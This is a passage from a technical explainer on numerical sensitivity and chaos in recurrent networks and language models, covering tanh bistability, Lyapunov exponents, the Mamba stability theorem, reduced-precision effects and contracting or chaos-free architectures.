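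Some tasks make the margin small regardless of rounding. An LSTM can count symbols by adding 1 to a cell entry each time, but its output depends on the tanh of that entry. Counts of 2 and 3 give tanh values of 0.964 and 0.995, which are easy to tell apart. The values for 5 and 6 differ by only 0.00008, and those for 10 and 11 round to the same 32-bit number. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on counting tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They attribute failures on longer strings to this loss of separation.

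### One changed token

In a closed loop, a flip also changes the inputs that follow. If a language model picks token $b$ instead of $a$, its next state is $f(h_t, b)$ instead of $f(h_t, a)$. The states of the two runs may have differed by only 0.00001 before the flip, but afterward the gap depends on how differently the two tokens affect the state, regardless of the size of the original error.

Before a flip, choosing a token stops the error from spreading through the text. Runs with margins of 3.00 and 2.99 produce the same token and therefore receive the same next input. In a recurrent model, the error can still persist in the state.

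A longer output is more likely to contain a flip. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that checks four tokens at a time and so rounds differently. The ordinary method gave identical text when run twice on each of 60 prompts. With the faster method, 32% of 150 outputs had diverged by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. These figures are close to the 36% and 59% that a constant risk of 0.7% per token would give.

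However, the risk varies widely between models and tasks. In a similar comparison, *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that only 6% of 2,700 outputs diverged within 100 tokens. All the divergences occurred where the top two scores were within 0.023 of each other, as they were at 1.1% of positions. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 41% of answers to mathematics problems diverged, compared with 81% of answers to a set of easy science questions.

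Outputs can differ in text and still have the same result. About two thirds of the diverged outputs in *Text Speeding Itself Up* later shared a run of eight tokens with the original. When Du and colleagues changed the number format of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19% of its answers to mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On programming problems, only 26% of its programs were identical token for token, but 98% had the same test outcome.

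### Two stable states

A nonlinear network can turn a small difference into a lasting one even if its outputs never return as inputs. One tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 is enough:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t).$$

With the input held at 0, a fixed point must satisfy $h = \tanh(2h)$, which has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.957. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small difference by the slope of the update, $2(1 - h^2)$. The slope is 2 at 0, so nearby states move away, and about 0.17 at ±0.957, so nearby states approach. Every positive starting state converges to +0.957 and every negative one to −0.957, so these two sets of states are the fixed points' basins of attraction, with 0 as the boundary between them.

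The table follows two runs that start on opposite sides of the boundary, 0.02 apart, and receive only zeros.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.158 | 0.306 | 0.546 | 0.798 | 0.921 |
| Second run | −0.010 | −0.040 | −0.158 | −0.306 | −0.546 | −0.798 | −0.921 |

If the network outputs "yes" for a positive state and "no" for a negative one, the two runs give opposite answers at every step, and their states soon become nearly as far apart as possible.

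A single input can also move the unit across the boundary. Suppose the unit has settled at +0.957 and receives an input of −1.9. The sum inside the tanh is 1.915 − 1.9 = 0.015, so the state drops almost to zero but stays positive, and it climbs back to +0.957 once the input returns to 0. An input of −2.0 instead makes the sum −0.085, so the state becomes negative. With the input back at 0, it then moves to −0.957 and stays there.

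The input needed to reverse the unit depends on its state, even between states that both give the output "yes". At +0.957 the threshold is −1.915, so an input of −0.7 only lowers the state to 0.838. If the same input arrives at step 6 of the first run in the table, when the state is still 0.306, the sum is 0.612 − 0.7 = −0.088 and the state ends up negative.

### Constant inputs and hysteresis

The two stable states survive a constant input if it is weak enough. A fixed point under input $x$ satisfies $h = \tanh(2h + x)$, which rearranges to

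$$x = \operatorname{artanh}(h) - 2h.$$

The slope of this curve is $1/(1 - h^2) - 2$, which is zero when $h^2 = 1/2$, or $h \approx \pm 0.707$. Putting these values back into the equation gives $x \approx \mp 0.533$. For any $x$ between −0.533 and 0.533, three values of $h$ solve the equation, and the outer two are stable. Outside that range, there is only one solution. Dave and colleagues prove the general version for a tanh unit with a large enough self-weight and a bias within some range. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) shows that the second stable state first appears when the self-weight passes 1.

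*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) uses this kind of unit to explain how a network can hold one bit despite noise. Inputs weaker than the limit never change the sign of a settled unit, however long they continue. A thousand inputs of −0.5 would lower the state to about 0.80, and it would recover afterwards. Inputs of −0.6 are just beyond the limit. Eleven in a row leave the state at about 0.15, from which it can still recover, and the twelfth takes it to −0.30.

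The limits also produce hysteresis, meaning that the unit's response to an input depends on whether the input rose or fell to its current value. If the input rises slowly from −1 to 1, the unit stays negative until the input passes 0.533. As the input falls back, the unit stays positive until the input passes −0.533. At an input of 0, the unit may therefore be in either state. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) demonstrates hysteresis in a similar neuron by ramping its bias up and down.

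In a network with many units, the boundary between two basins is a surface. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes trained networks in which a saddle, a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, marks this boundary. An input large enough to carry the state across the boundary makes the network settle at a different stable point. But a basin can affect the output only if some permitted input leads to it. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) counts a network as multistable for a set of input sequences only if those sequences lead from the given starting state to more than one attractor.

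### The cost of a lasting memory

Two stable states allow a memory that does not fade. Vecoven and colleagues built a recurrent cell that can switch between having one stable state and two. They tested whether networks given 600 random numbers could reproduce the first. LSTMs and GRUs had a mean squared error of roughly 1, about as bad as guessing zero every time, while a network of one version of the new cell had an error of 0.0005. In a related task, more cells in its middle layers gained a second stable state as the relevant inputs arrived.

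Bengio and colleagues show that deep inside a basin, noise has little lasting effect, but neither does a small change in the starting state, so training by gradient descent gets almost no signal from early events. Elsewhere in the basin, uncertainty about the state can grow exponentially for a time, and a small disturbance may push the network into the wrong basin. In the tanh unit with zero input, a small difference grows while the state is between about −0.44 and 0.44 and shrinks outside that range.

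A linear layer whose multiplier is between 0 and 1 cannot have two stable states under a constant input, because it approaches the same state from every start, as in the parity proof. But a closed loop can supply what the linear update lacks. Suppose a model outputs $y_t = +1$ when its state is positive and $y_t = -1$ when it is negative, and then reads that output back in:

$$h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1y_{t-1}.$$

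From a state of +0.01, the output is +1, so the next state is 0.109, and the state keeps rising towards 1. From −0.01, it falls towards −1. The two runs settle on opposite answers because each takes its own output as input. If both received the same inputs, the difference between their states would shrink by 10% at every step, so a test that feeds both runs a fixed recording would not show the reversal.

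### Exponential growth

In both of these examples, the state eventually settles. In a chaotic network it never does, and nearby states separate at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. To define it, let two runs receive the same inputs and start a tiny distance apart. Each step multiplies the difference by a matrix $J_t$, which holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. For a typical initial direction $u$, the largest Lyapunov exponent is

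$$\lambda = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\lVert J_T \cdots J_2 J_1 u \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

If the state is a single number, the exponent is the average logarithm of the size of the update's slope. It depends on the inputs as well as the weights, because both affect $J_t$. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, estimate it by running a network on sequences from its test data and averaging the growth over 100 steps and 10 sequences. If the exponent is negative, small differences die out, and if it is positive and the network's state is bounded, the network is chaotic.

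As the textbook *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains, an initial error $\delta_0$ grows to roughly $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$ after $T$ steps. A prediction is usable until this reaches the largest error that one can tolerate, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

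For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 1$, an initial error of $10^{-7}$ gives a horizon of about 161 steps. Making the error ten million times smaller, $10^{-14}$, only doubles the horizon to 322 steps, because $\ln 10^{14}$ is twice $\ln 10^7$. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds 23 steps.

A toy rule shows where the logarithm comes from. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left. Whether the number is at least one half after 20 steps therefore depends on the 21st binary digit of the starting value, and predicting one step further requires one more digit. Small errors double at every step, so $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the two horizons for $\Delta = 1$ are 23.3 and 46.5 steps.

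For a decision, $\Delta$ is naturally the smallest change in state that could flip it, $m / \lVert w_b - w_a \rVert$. Making the margin ten times as wide then adds only $2.3/\lambda$ steps, the same number that one more digit of accuracy adds. The formula is an approximation that holds while the difference is small, and a particular pair of runs may separate faster or slower than the average rate.

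*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to text generation and notes that nobody has measured the exponent there. Jones (2026) made a related measurement on an altered loop in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. He fed back the average of all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model), weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either repeated itself or became chaotic, with positive exponents over the steps he measured.

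Jones then changed only the batch layout, which alters the rounding. In the smallest model, running in 64-bit arithmetic, this changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. This is good evidence that whether a run is repeatable depends on how fast small differences grow, not just on the size of the rounding error. The result doesn't transfer directly to ordinary generation, where picking a single token hides small differences until one changes which token is picked.

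### Opposite answers without chaos

The tanh unit shows that two basins are enough to produce lasting opposite outputs without chaos. Under a constant input, the unit cannot be chaotic. Its update always gives a higher output for a higher state, so a state that rises at one step rises or stays level at the next. Since it can't rise beyond 1, it must settle, and the same argument applies to a falling state. At either stable point the Lyapunov exponent is $\ln 0.17$, or about −1.8, so small differences there die out quickly, but the runs that started at +0.01 and −0.01 settle at different stable points and remain apart.

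Near the boundary, differences grow for a few steps. With $\lambda = \ln 2$, the horizon formula predicts that a state of 0.01 needs 6.5 steps to reach 0.9, but it needs eight because growth slows as the state rises. This brief growth has little effect on a long-run average. An engineer who measured exponents only on runs that stayed in the positive basin would get negative values, with no sign of the other basin. Ruling out a second basin requires a stronger property, such as contraction, in which any two states that receive the same inputs approach each other at a guaranteed rate.

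Chaos does not necessarily reverse a decision. If a network's state fluctuates chaotically but never changes the score difference by more than 0.1, a choice with a margin of 0.5 stays the same. A positive Lyapunov exponent in a trained LSTM would therefore mean that its exact state is hard to predict far ahead, but its outputs could still be reliable.

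## Are trained recurrent models chaotic?

Published tests of trained recurrent models have produced conflicting results on whether they are chaotic, partly because researchers ran the models under different conditions. Some gave the network no input, some gave it real text, and others fed its own output back to it. At least one trained LSTM behaved chaotically with no input, but even large differences in its state faded when it was given real text. There is less evidence about networks that are fed their own output.

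### An LSTM with no input

*A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) begins with an LSTM of two units. Its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, rounded to whole numbers, and every input is zero. The network's state is four numbers, two in the cell state and two in the hidden state. From most starting states, the network moves onto a strange attractor, a fractal set of states on which it never repeats a state.

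They then made 100,000 copies of one starting state, changing each of its four numbers by at most 10⁻⁷. After 200 steps, the copies had spread over essentially the whole attractor. Someone who knew the starting state to seven decimal places could therefore predict only that the network would be somewhere on the attractor. In a second test, two states on the attractor began 10⁻⁷ apart and were far apart after about 50 steps. Growth from 10⁻⁷ to about 1 in 50 steps implies a Lyapunov exponent of roughly $\ln(10^7)/50 \approx 0.32$, so a small difference doubles about every two steps.

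The experiment proves that LSTMs can be chaotic, but it used unusual weights, some as large as 9. Vogt and colleagues started training their LSTMs from weights no larger than 0.5.

Laurent and von Brecht therefore repeated the test on an LSTM with 228 units, trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With every input set to zero, two runs that began almost identically stayed close at first and then separated. Neither settled into a repeating pattern in the 1,600 steps plotted.

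The result was the opposite with real text as input. When two runs started from very different states and received the same words, their states converged after about 70 steps. The published evidence is limited, since the plot shows only one pair of runs and one of the 228 numbers in the exposed vector.

### How input can suppress or cause chaos

A strong input can erase the difference between two states by pushing units to the flat ends of their activation function. For example, if the input stays at 0, the tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 goes to opposite fixed points from the states +0.01 and −0.01. A single input of 3 instead sends both states to about 0.995, only 0.0004 apart. Once the input returns to 0, both runs settle at +0.957.

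Input does not always have this effect. When Vogt and colleagues fed random inputs to an untrained tanh network, it was stable, borderline or chaotic depending on the size of its recurrent weights.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021) found in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* that input can even make some networks chaotic. They analysed large random networks with two kinds of gate. An update gate controls how fast each unit changes, and an output gate scales the signal that each unit sends to the others. If the output gate acts almost like a switch, a stable fixed point and chaotic activity coexist over a range of weight sizes. In that range, a constant input can make a quiet network strongly chaotic. With larger weights, the network is chaotic without input, and the same input suppresses the chaos.

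The update gate moves many exponents towards zero, so differences in state last a long time without growing much. This is useful for memory, and the theory explains why gated networks can keep running totals without finely tuned weights. But the theory assumes random weights, and trained weights aren't random, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular trained LSTM is stable.

### Text that repeats

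Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, argue that trained networks are not chaotic in practice. They trained a tanh network and an LSTM, each with 300 hidden units, on *Anna Karenina* and then had them generate text. At each step, the network read its own most probable word from the previous step, without random sampling. They did about 15,000 runs per setting, starting from different words.

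The test was whether the output settled into a repeating sequence of words. Each run continued for 2,000 to 20,000 steps before the search for a period began, and then for another 2,000 to 40,000 steps to confirm it. Every run was periodic. The table gives the average period, in words, after different numbers of passes through the training text.

| Passes through the text | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
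|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 4 | 39 | 234 | 182 | 101 |
| LSTM | 3 | 27 | 2,408 | 3,713 | 4,018 |

The networks were also run with no input, starting from random states. All of these runs had a period of 1, and plots of some hidden states showed them approaching a single fixed point.

This result and the chaos found in the LSTM with 228 units could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The two networks differed in size, training text and training method. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou also reproduced chaos using weights from earlier work, and concluded that weights that produce chaos exist but do not arise from ordinary training.

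The length of the runs may also matter. Laurent and von Brecht plotted 1,600 steps, while Vakilipourtakalou and Mou waited longer than that before looking for a period. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that chaos in a finite network can be temporary, ending at a stable fixed point after a time that grows with the network's size. Such a network would look chaotic in Laurent and von Brecht's study and settled in Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's. Jones also saw chaos end in his altered transformer loop. In a random sample of settings that his shorter test had classified as chaotic, 74% stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

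### Periodic text and sensitivity

Periodic output is weaker evidence against chaos than it seems, because a computer can store only finitely many states, so any deterministic closed loop must eventually repeat. For example, the rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part is chaotic in exact arithmetic. On a computer that keeps 53 binary digits after the point, each step removes one digit, so every run reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. A search for periods would find a single fixed point and no chaos.

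Most chaotic rules take longer to repeat on a computer. If a rule jumps among $N$ states like a random function, it typically returns to an earlier state after around $\sqrt{N}$ steps. With ten million states, that is a few thousand steps, close to the LSTM's average period. A chaotic network with 300 units would probably visit far more states than that, so rounding is not the likeliest explanation for these cycles, and it can't explain the short ones. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou did not check directly for chaos by starting two runs from nearly identical states and measuring the gap between them.

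Small differences can also grow temporarily within a stable cycle. Suppose a cycle of 4,018 words multiplies a small difference by 1.05 at each of the first 200 words and by 0.99 at each of the rest. Over the whole cycle, the difference shrinks to less than a trillionth of its original size. But over the first 200 words it grows about 17,000-fold, so a user who reads a 200-word answer could see only the part where differences grow.

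Even if all runs become periodic, runs from different words may enter different cycles. Near the boundary between two basins, a tiny difference determines which text the network repeats forever. The study reports average periods but not the number of distinct cycles. Jones proved that his own loop has attracting cycles of periods 2 and 3 at the same setting.

The result also depends on always choosing the most probable word. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* studied how random sampling frees transformers from repetition. If the repeated word leads its best rival by a score gap $g$, the chance of leaving the loop at any one step is roughly $e^{-g/T}$ at temperature $T$. Over $N$ steps, escape becomes likely once $N e^{-g/T}$ is about 1, which gives

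$$T \approx \frac{g}{\ln N}.$$

For a gap of 5, this temperature is about 1.1 for 100 words and 0.54 for 10,000. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* found the same $1/\ln N$ pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers, although the gap widened as a loop continued. Larger models needed higher temperatures to escape the loop.

### Chaos before training

A network might be chaotic before training. *On Scrambling Phenomena for Randomly Initialized Recurrent Networks* (Chatziafratis, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that receive no input and whose state is one number between 0 and 1. At each step, the state passes through a hidden layer of $k$ units, and the network clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

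The probability of chaos depends on the variance of the random weights. In a layer of width $k$, if the variance is $2/k$, a common choice known as He initialisation, the probability provably stays above a fixed positive value however wide the layer is. If the variance is only $1/(4k \log k)$, the probability is at most $1/k$. If it is $\sigma^2/k$ and $\sigma$ grows without limit as the layer widens, the probability approaches 1.

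Their proof depends on finding three states that the network visits in a repeating cycle. Li and Yorke showed in 1975 that a continuous rule on a line with such a cycle also has an uncountable set of starting states with a chaotic property: the sequences from any two of them come arbitrarily close and move apart again, infinitely often. To find the cycle, the proof treats the output before clipping as a random walk, with the current state $x$ in place of time. If this output is above 1 at one $x$ and below 0 at a larger $x$, a cycle of three must exist.

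In simulations of 10,000 small random networks for each of five initialisation methods, between 2.3% and 13.8% had such a cycle. These figures do not tell us how often a typical run is chaotic, because the chaotic states may be too rare for a random start to hit. The following rule has the same form as their networks, with two hidden units:

$$f(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(3\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 6\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)$$

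Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The rule has the three-step cycle 3/28, 9/28, 27/28, so it is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense, but almost every run ends at 0. Any state between 1/3 and 2/3 goes to 1, then to 0, and stays there. One third of all starting states are in this range, and at each later step another third of the remainder enter it. After ten steps, only 1.2% of starting states have avoided it, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

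The example shows that a cycle of three does not rule out this kind of unobservable chaos, although Chatziafratis and colleagues claim that their theorem rules it out in random networks. Their result does show that ordinary initialisation can produce rules with complicated behaviour, but it doesn't cover trained networks or networks with input.

### Exponents measured in trained models

Vogt and colleagues trained 60 LSTMs of 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, each with a different combination of two training settings. The networks whose largest Lyapunov exponent was closer to zero predicted better. The exponents changed mostly during the first few passes through the text, so their values at initialisation are a poor guide to the trained network.

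Memory may be one reason for this link. At an exponent of −0.1, a small difference in the network's state shrinks to 37% of its size in ten characters. At −0.01, the same decay takes a hundred. When these differences shrink quickly, the network also loses information about earlier text quickly. Vogt and colleagues suggest that slower decay lets the training signal reach further back, but they did not test this. In a second task, predicting human movement from sensor data, the average of all the exponents was the more useful guide.

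Using these exponents to rule out sensitivity has two problems. They come from runs of only 100 steps, so they could miss a rare or late burst of growth. The calculation also follows changes in the exposed vector $h_t$ while holding the previous cell state fixed, so it leaves out differences carried through the forget gate. A gate of 0.99 preserves 99% of a difference in the cell at each step. The measurement takes only about 4% as long as training, though, so developers could routinely run a fuller version.

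More recent measurements mostly concern other architectures. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports a largest exponent of 0.196 ± 0.016 for a language model with 96 million parameters that applies a self-attention block repeatedly. At that rate, a small difference doubles about every 3.5 repetitions, and the paper calls the model mildly chaotic. The model still predicted text about as well as a GPT-2 model trained on the same data, with a validation loss of 5.67 compared with 5.58. Its exponent isn't comparable with those of the LSTMs, because it measures growth per repetition of the block rather than per word.

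*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signs of chaos in transformers that reason step by step, and tracks how their components amplify or suppress a small disturbance from layer to layer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* found that training made each layer of Pythia models stretch disturbances more, but the directions stretched by consecutive layers lined up less well. A transformer has between 6 and about 100 layers, so a disturbance grows over a limited number of steps. That growth can make outputs sensitive to small changes without being chaos in the long-run sense.

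### The stability theorem for Mamba

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves from the equations that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is never positive. The proof was a response to advice in the official Mamba code against training in reduced precision, because rounding errors might build up in the recurrence.

The proof uses the transition entries. If two copies of a layer receive the same inputs, the terms $B_t x_t$ cancel when one subtracts their states. Entry $i$ of the difference then changes only through multiplication by $e^{\Delta_t A_i}$. After $T$ steps, the total factor is

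$$e^{\Delta_1 A_i} \cdot e^{\Delta_2 A_i} \cdots e^{\Delta_T A_i} = e^{A_i(\Delta_1 + \cdots + \Delta_T)}.$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $T$ gives the exponent for that entry:

$$\lambda_i = A_i \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

The software computes $A_i$ as minus an exponential, so it is always negative, and the step size $\Delta_t$ is always positive. Their product therefore cannot be positive, whatever values training gives the weights. With $A_i = -1$, the exponent is minus the average step size.

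An LSTM has no such guarantee, because a difference in state also changes its gates, which then act differently on the two runs.

The theorem rules out exponential growth, but a difference can still last a long time. If the step sizes approach zero, the exponent can be zero and the difference may never disappear. The proof also considers only a small change to one state and one input, followed by identical inputs, while reduced precision adds a new rounding error at every token.

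### Does lower precision change the answers?

To test the practical effect, Halloran and colleagues ran Mamba models in 32-bit, FP16 and BF16 arithmetic on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They compared these models with Pythia transformers of similar size, trained on the same text. The largest models had 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the average absolute change in accuracy from the 32-bit result, in percentage points.

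| Format | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Neither architecture was clearly more robust. In BF16, accuracy changed by more than one point for one Mamba model and two Pythia models. After fine-tuning with combinations of lower precision and partial weight updates, Mamba's average change was 0.10 in FP16 and 0.18 in BF16, while Pythia's was 0.14 in FP16 and 0.28 in BF16.

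These results are reassuring for people who want to train Mamba cheaply, but they are a weak test of the theorem. Pythia is not recurrent over tokens, yet its accuracy changed by about as much as Mamba's. To show that the sign of the exponent matters, the experiment would have to include a recurrent model with a positive exponent.

Individual answers can also change without affecting accuracy, for example if 300 in 10,000 go from right to wrong and another 300 go from wrong to right. And MMLU normally requires only a choice among four options, so errors have little opportunity to spread through generated text. Weng and colleagues found that long reasoning is more sensitive to errors in the recurrent state, although they tested Qwen3.5-9B, which uses DeltaNet-type recurrent layers rather than Mamba's.

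### Stacked layers

The theorem covers one layer, while a working Mamba model has dozens. If the tokens are fixed, much of the argument still applies, because information within a step flows only upwards. Vogt and colleagues point out that, for stacked recurrent networks in general, the matrix of derivatives is block triangular, with each layer's own derivatives on the diagonal. A difference in the bottom layer fades, the second layer then receives nearly identical inputs, and its difference can fade too, provided that each layer's multipliers stay at least a fixed distance below 1 and the effect of one layer on the next stays bounded.

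However, the difference can grow considerably before it fades. Suppose that two layers each keep 90% of a difference per token, and that the lower layer passes its difference to the upper one multiplied by 10:

$$d^{(1)}_t = 0.9\,d^{(1)}_{t-1}, \qquad d^{(2)}_t = 0.9\,d^{(2)}_{t-1} + 10\,d^{(1)}_t.$$

If two starting states differ only in the lower layer, by $\delta$, the upper layer's difference after $t$ tokens is $10t(0.9)^t\delta$. This grows to about $35\delta$ after ten tokens and falls to $0.03\delta$ after a hundred. Both layers have a negative exponent, $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$, but the output around the tenth token could still be quite sensitive to the starting state. More layers can make the temporary growth larger and longer.

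In a hybrid model, which combines recurrent and attention layers, a difference in initial state can continue to have an effect even if every recurrent layer has a negative Lyapunov exponent. If an attention layer sits above a recurrent layer whose state differs between two runs, the keys and values it stores at each token reflect that difference. These entries stay in the cache after the recurrent states have converged, and later tokens can still attend to them.

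### When Mamba reads its own output

The theorem assumes that both runs receive identical inputs. Because a model generating text reads back its own tokens, this assumption fails once the two runs choose different tokens, however small the difference between them was before. The linear loop described earlier reads back the sign of its own state, so nearby starting states can lead to opposite answers, yet its Lyapunov exponent is −0.105 along every run that avoids the boundary at 0.

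The Lyapunov exponent misses this because it uses slopes, and a small enough change in the scores doesn't change which token is highest. The slope of the choice is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined. The formula that Jones derived for his continuous loop shows how the sensitivity becomes concentrated at ties. Its output stage contributes the covariance of the token embeddings, divided by the temperature. With only two candidate tokens, this is proportional to

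$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T},$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of them. If their scores differ by 1, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts this factor from 0.21 to 0.0005. At an exact tie, the same change raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes insensitive nearly everywhere and extremely sensitive in a few places.

So a Mamba model could have only negative Lyapunov exponents and still generate a different document after a tiny disturbance. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare complete generated runs and record where the tokens first differ.

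### Newer transition matrices

Halloran and colleagues' proof depends on diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1, which some newer models don't use. A similar argument works for DeltaNet. Its matrix is symmetric, so it can stretch a vector by at most the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which is 1 even in the version that allows negative eigenvalues. No product of such matrices can enlarge a difference, so the exponent cannot be positive. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the state by a decay factor, which makes the exponent negative if the factor stays a fixed distance below 1.

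Complex multipliers, as in Mamba-3, rotate the state as well as rescaling it. Rotation doesn't change the distance between two states, so the exponent depends only on the multipliers' magnitudes and is at most zero if none of these exceeds 1.

Some tasks require an exponent of zero. Two copies of a parity model that start at "odd" and "even" must always give opposite answers to the same input, so the difference between their states must never fade. The wider eigenvalue range lets linear models solve parity by allowing this difference to persist. This gives the model an exact memory, but an error in the stored bit lasts as long as the correct value would have.

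With unrestricted matrices, even small eigenvalues do not guarantee stability. Suppose that two tokens have the transition matrices

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so differences fade in a text that repeats either token. But when the tokens alternate, the state is repeatedly multiplied by $PQ$, which has an eigenvalue of about 4.49, so differences grow by a factor of about 2.1 per token, an exponent of 0.75. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the linear model that tracked permutations with one layer used a full input-dependent matrix of this general kind. To keep such a model stable on every text, its designers would have to limit how far each matrix can stretch the state, as well as its eigenvalues.

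## When does the starting state stop mattering?

If two runs of a recurrent model start in different states but receive the same inputs, the difference between them may die out. Contraction guarantees that it does, and at a minimum speed. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call a model contracting if, for any two starting states $a$ and $b$ and any shared sequence of inputs,

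$$\lVert h^a_t - h^b_t \rVert \le K \alpha^t \lVert a - b \rVert,$$

where $K$ is positive, $\alpha$ is at least 0 and below 1, and both stay the same for all starting states and inputs. The constant $K$ leaves room for temporary growth. In the earlier example of two stacked layers, a difference grew 35-fold before it faded, yet that model meets the definition with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $K$ of about 70.

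The echo state property is weaker because it requires the gap between the two runs to shrink to zero, but not at any particular rate. The name comes from echo state networks, which keep their random recurrent weights fixed and train only the output function. Once the starting state's influence has died out, such a network's state depends only on its inputs.

The contraction bound also gives a forgetting time. With $K = 1$, a difference falls below a thousandth of its original size once $\alpha^t < 0.001$, that is, once

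$$t > \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

Suppose two runs of a network start in different states and receive the same inputs, and that after $t$ steps the difference between their states is at most $K r^t$ times its initial size. If $K$ is 1, the difference is guaranteed to shrink to a thousandth of its initial size within 66 steps when the rate $r$ is 0.9, and within 688 steps when it is 0.99. If $K$ is 10, the guarantee takes 88 and 917 steps instead. Whether a thousandth is small enough for both runs to give the same answer depends on the decision margin, which is how far the network's output is from switching to a different answer.

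Contraction is sometimes easy to prove for a tanh network. As in the proof for Mamba, the shared input cancels when we subtract one copy's sum from the other's. Tanh never enlarges a difference, so each step multiplies the gap between the copies by at most the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If that factor is below 1, the network contracts for every input.

Other networks contract only on some inputs. The tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 has two stable states when its input is 0, so the state it settles into depends on where it started. If every input is at least 3, the sum inside the tanh is at least $-2 + 3 = 1$. The slope of the update is then at most $2(1 - \tanh^2 1) \approx 0.84$, so the gap between two runs shrinks to at most 0.84 of its size at each step. The trained LSTM whose runs separated on zeros and converged on real text may be a larger example of this.

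### The chaos-free network

Laurent and von Brecht designed a network that provably forgets its starting state when its input is zero. They call it the chaos-free network, and its update is

$$h_t = \theta_t \odot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \odot \tanh(W x_t).$$

The network computes the forget gate $\theta_t$ and the input gate $\eta_t$ from the current input and the previous state, as an LSTM does, but it has no separate cell state. Both gates lie between 0 and 1.

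The proof of convergence is short. With zero input, the second term vanishes because $\tanh(0) = 0$. After one step every entry of the state lies between −1 and 1, so the sum inside the forget gate can't exceed some number $C$, and the gate can't exceed $\sigma(C)$, which is below 1. Since $|\tanh(h)| \le |h|$, each entry satisfies

$$|h_t| \le \sigma(C)\,|h_{t-1}|$$

and shrinks towards 0 from any start. The guaranteed speed may be low. For $C = 5$ the factor is 0.993, and a thousandfold reduction could take 1,029 steps.

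Extra layers slow the decay. In layer $\ell$, Laurent and von Brecht bound the state after $k$ steps of zero input by a constant times $(1+k)^{\ell-1}\Theta^k$, where $\Theta$ is the largest gate value involved. If $\Theta$ is 0.9 and the constant is 1, the bound drops below a thousandth after 66 steps in the first layer and 111 in the second. They also fed a trained two-layer network 1,000 words of text, followed only by zeros, and measured the decay. The ten slowest units in the first layer held information for 10 to 20 steps, and the ten slowest in the second held it for about 100.

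The chaos-free network predicts text nearly as well as an LSTM. On Penn Treebank, with five million parameters each, a two-layer chaos-free network had a test perplexity of 106.3 and a one-layer LSTM had 105.1. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.) On a larger dataset, with 46.4 million parameters each, the scores were 142.0 and 139.9. This is good evidence that models of this size don't need the capacity for chaos to predict words, but weaker evidence about tasks that require exact memory.

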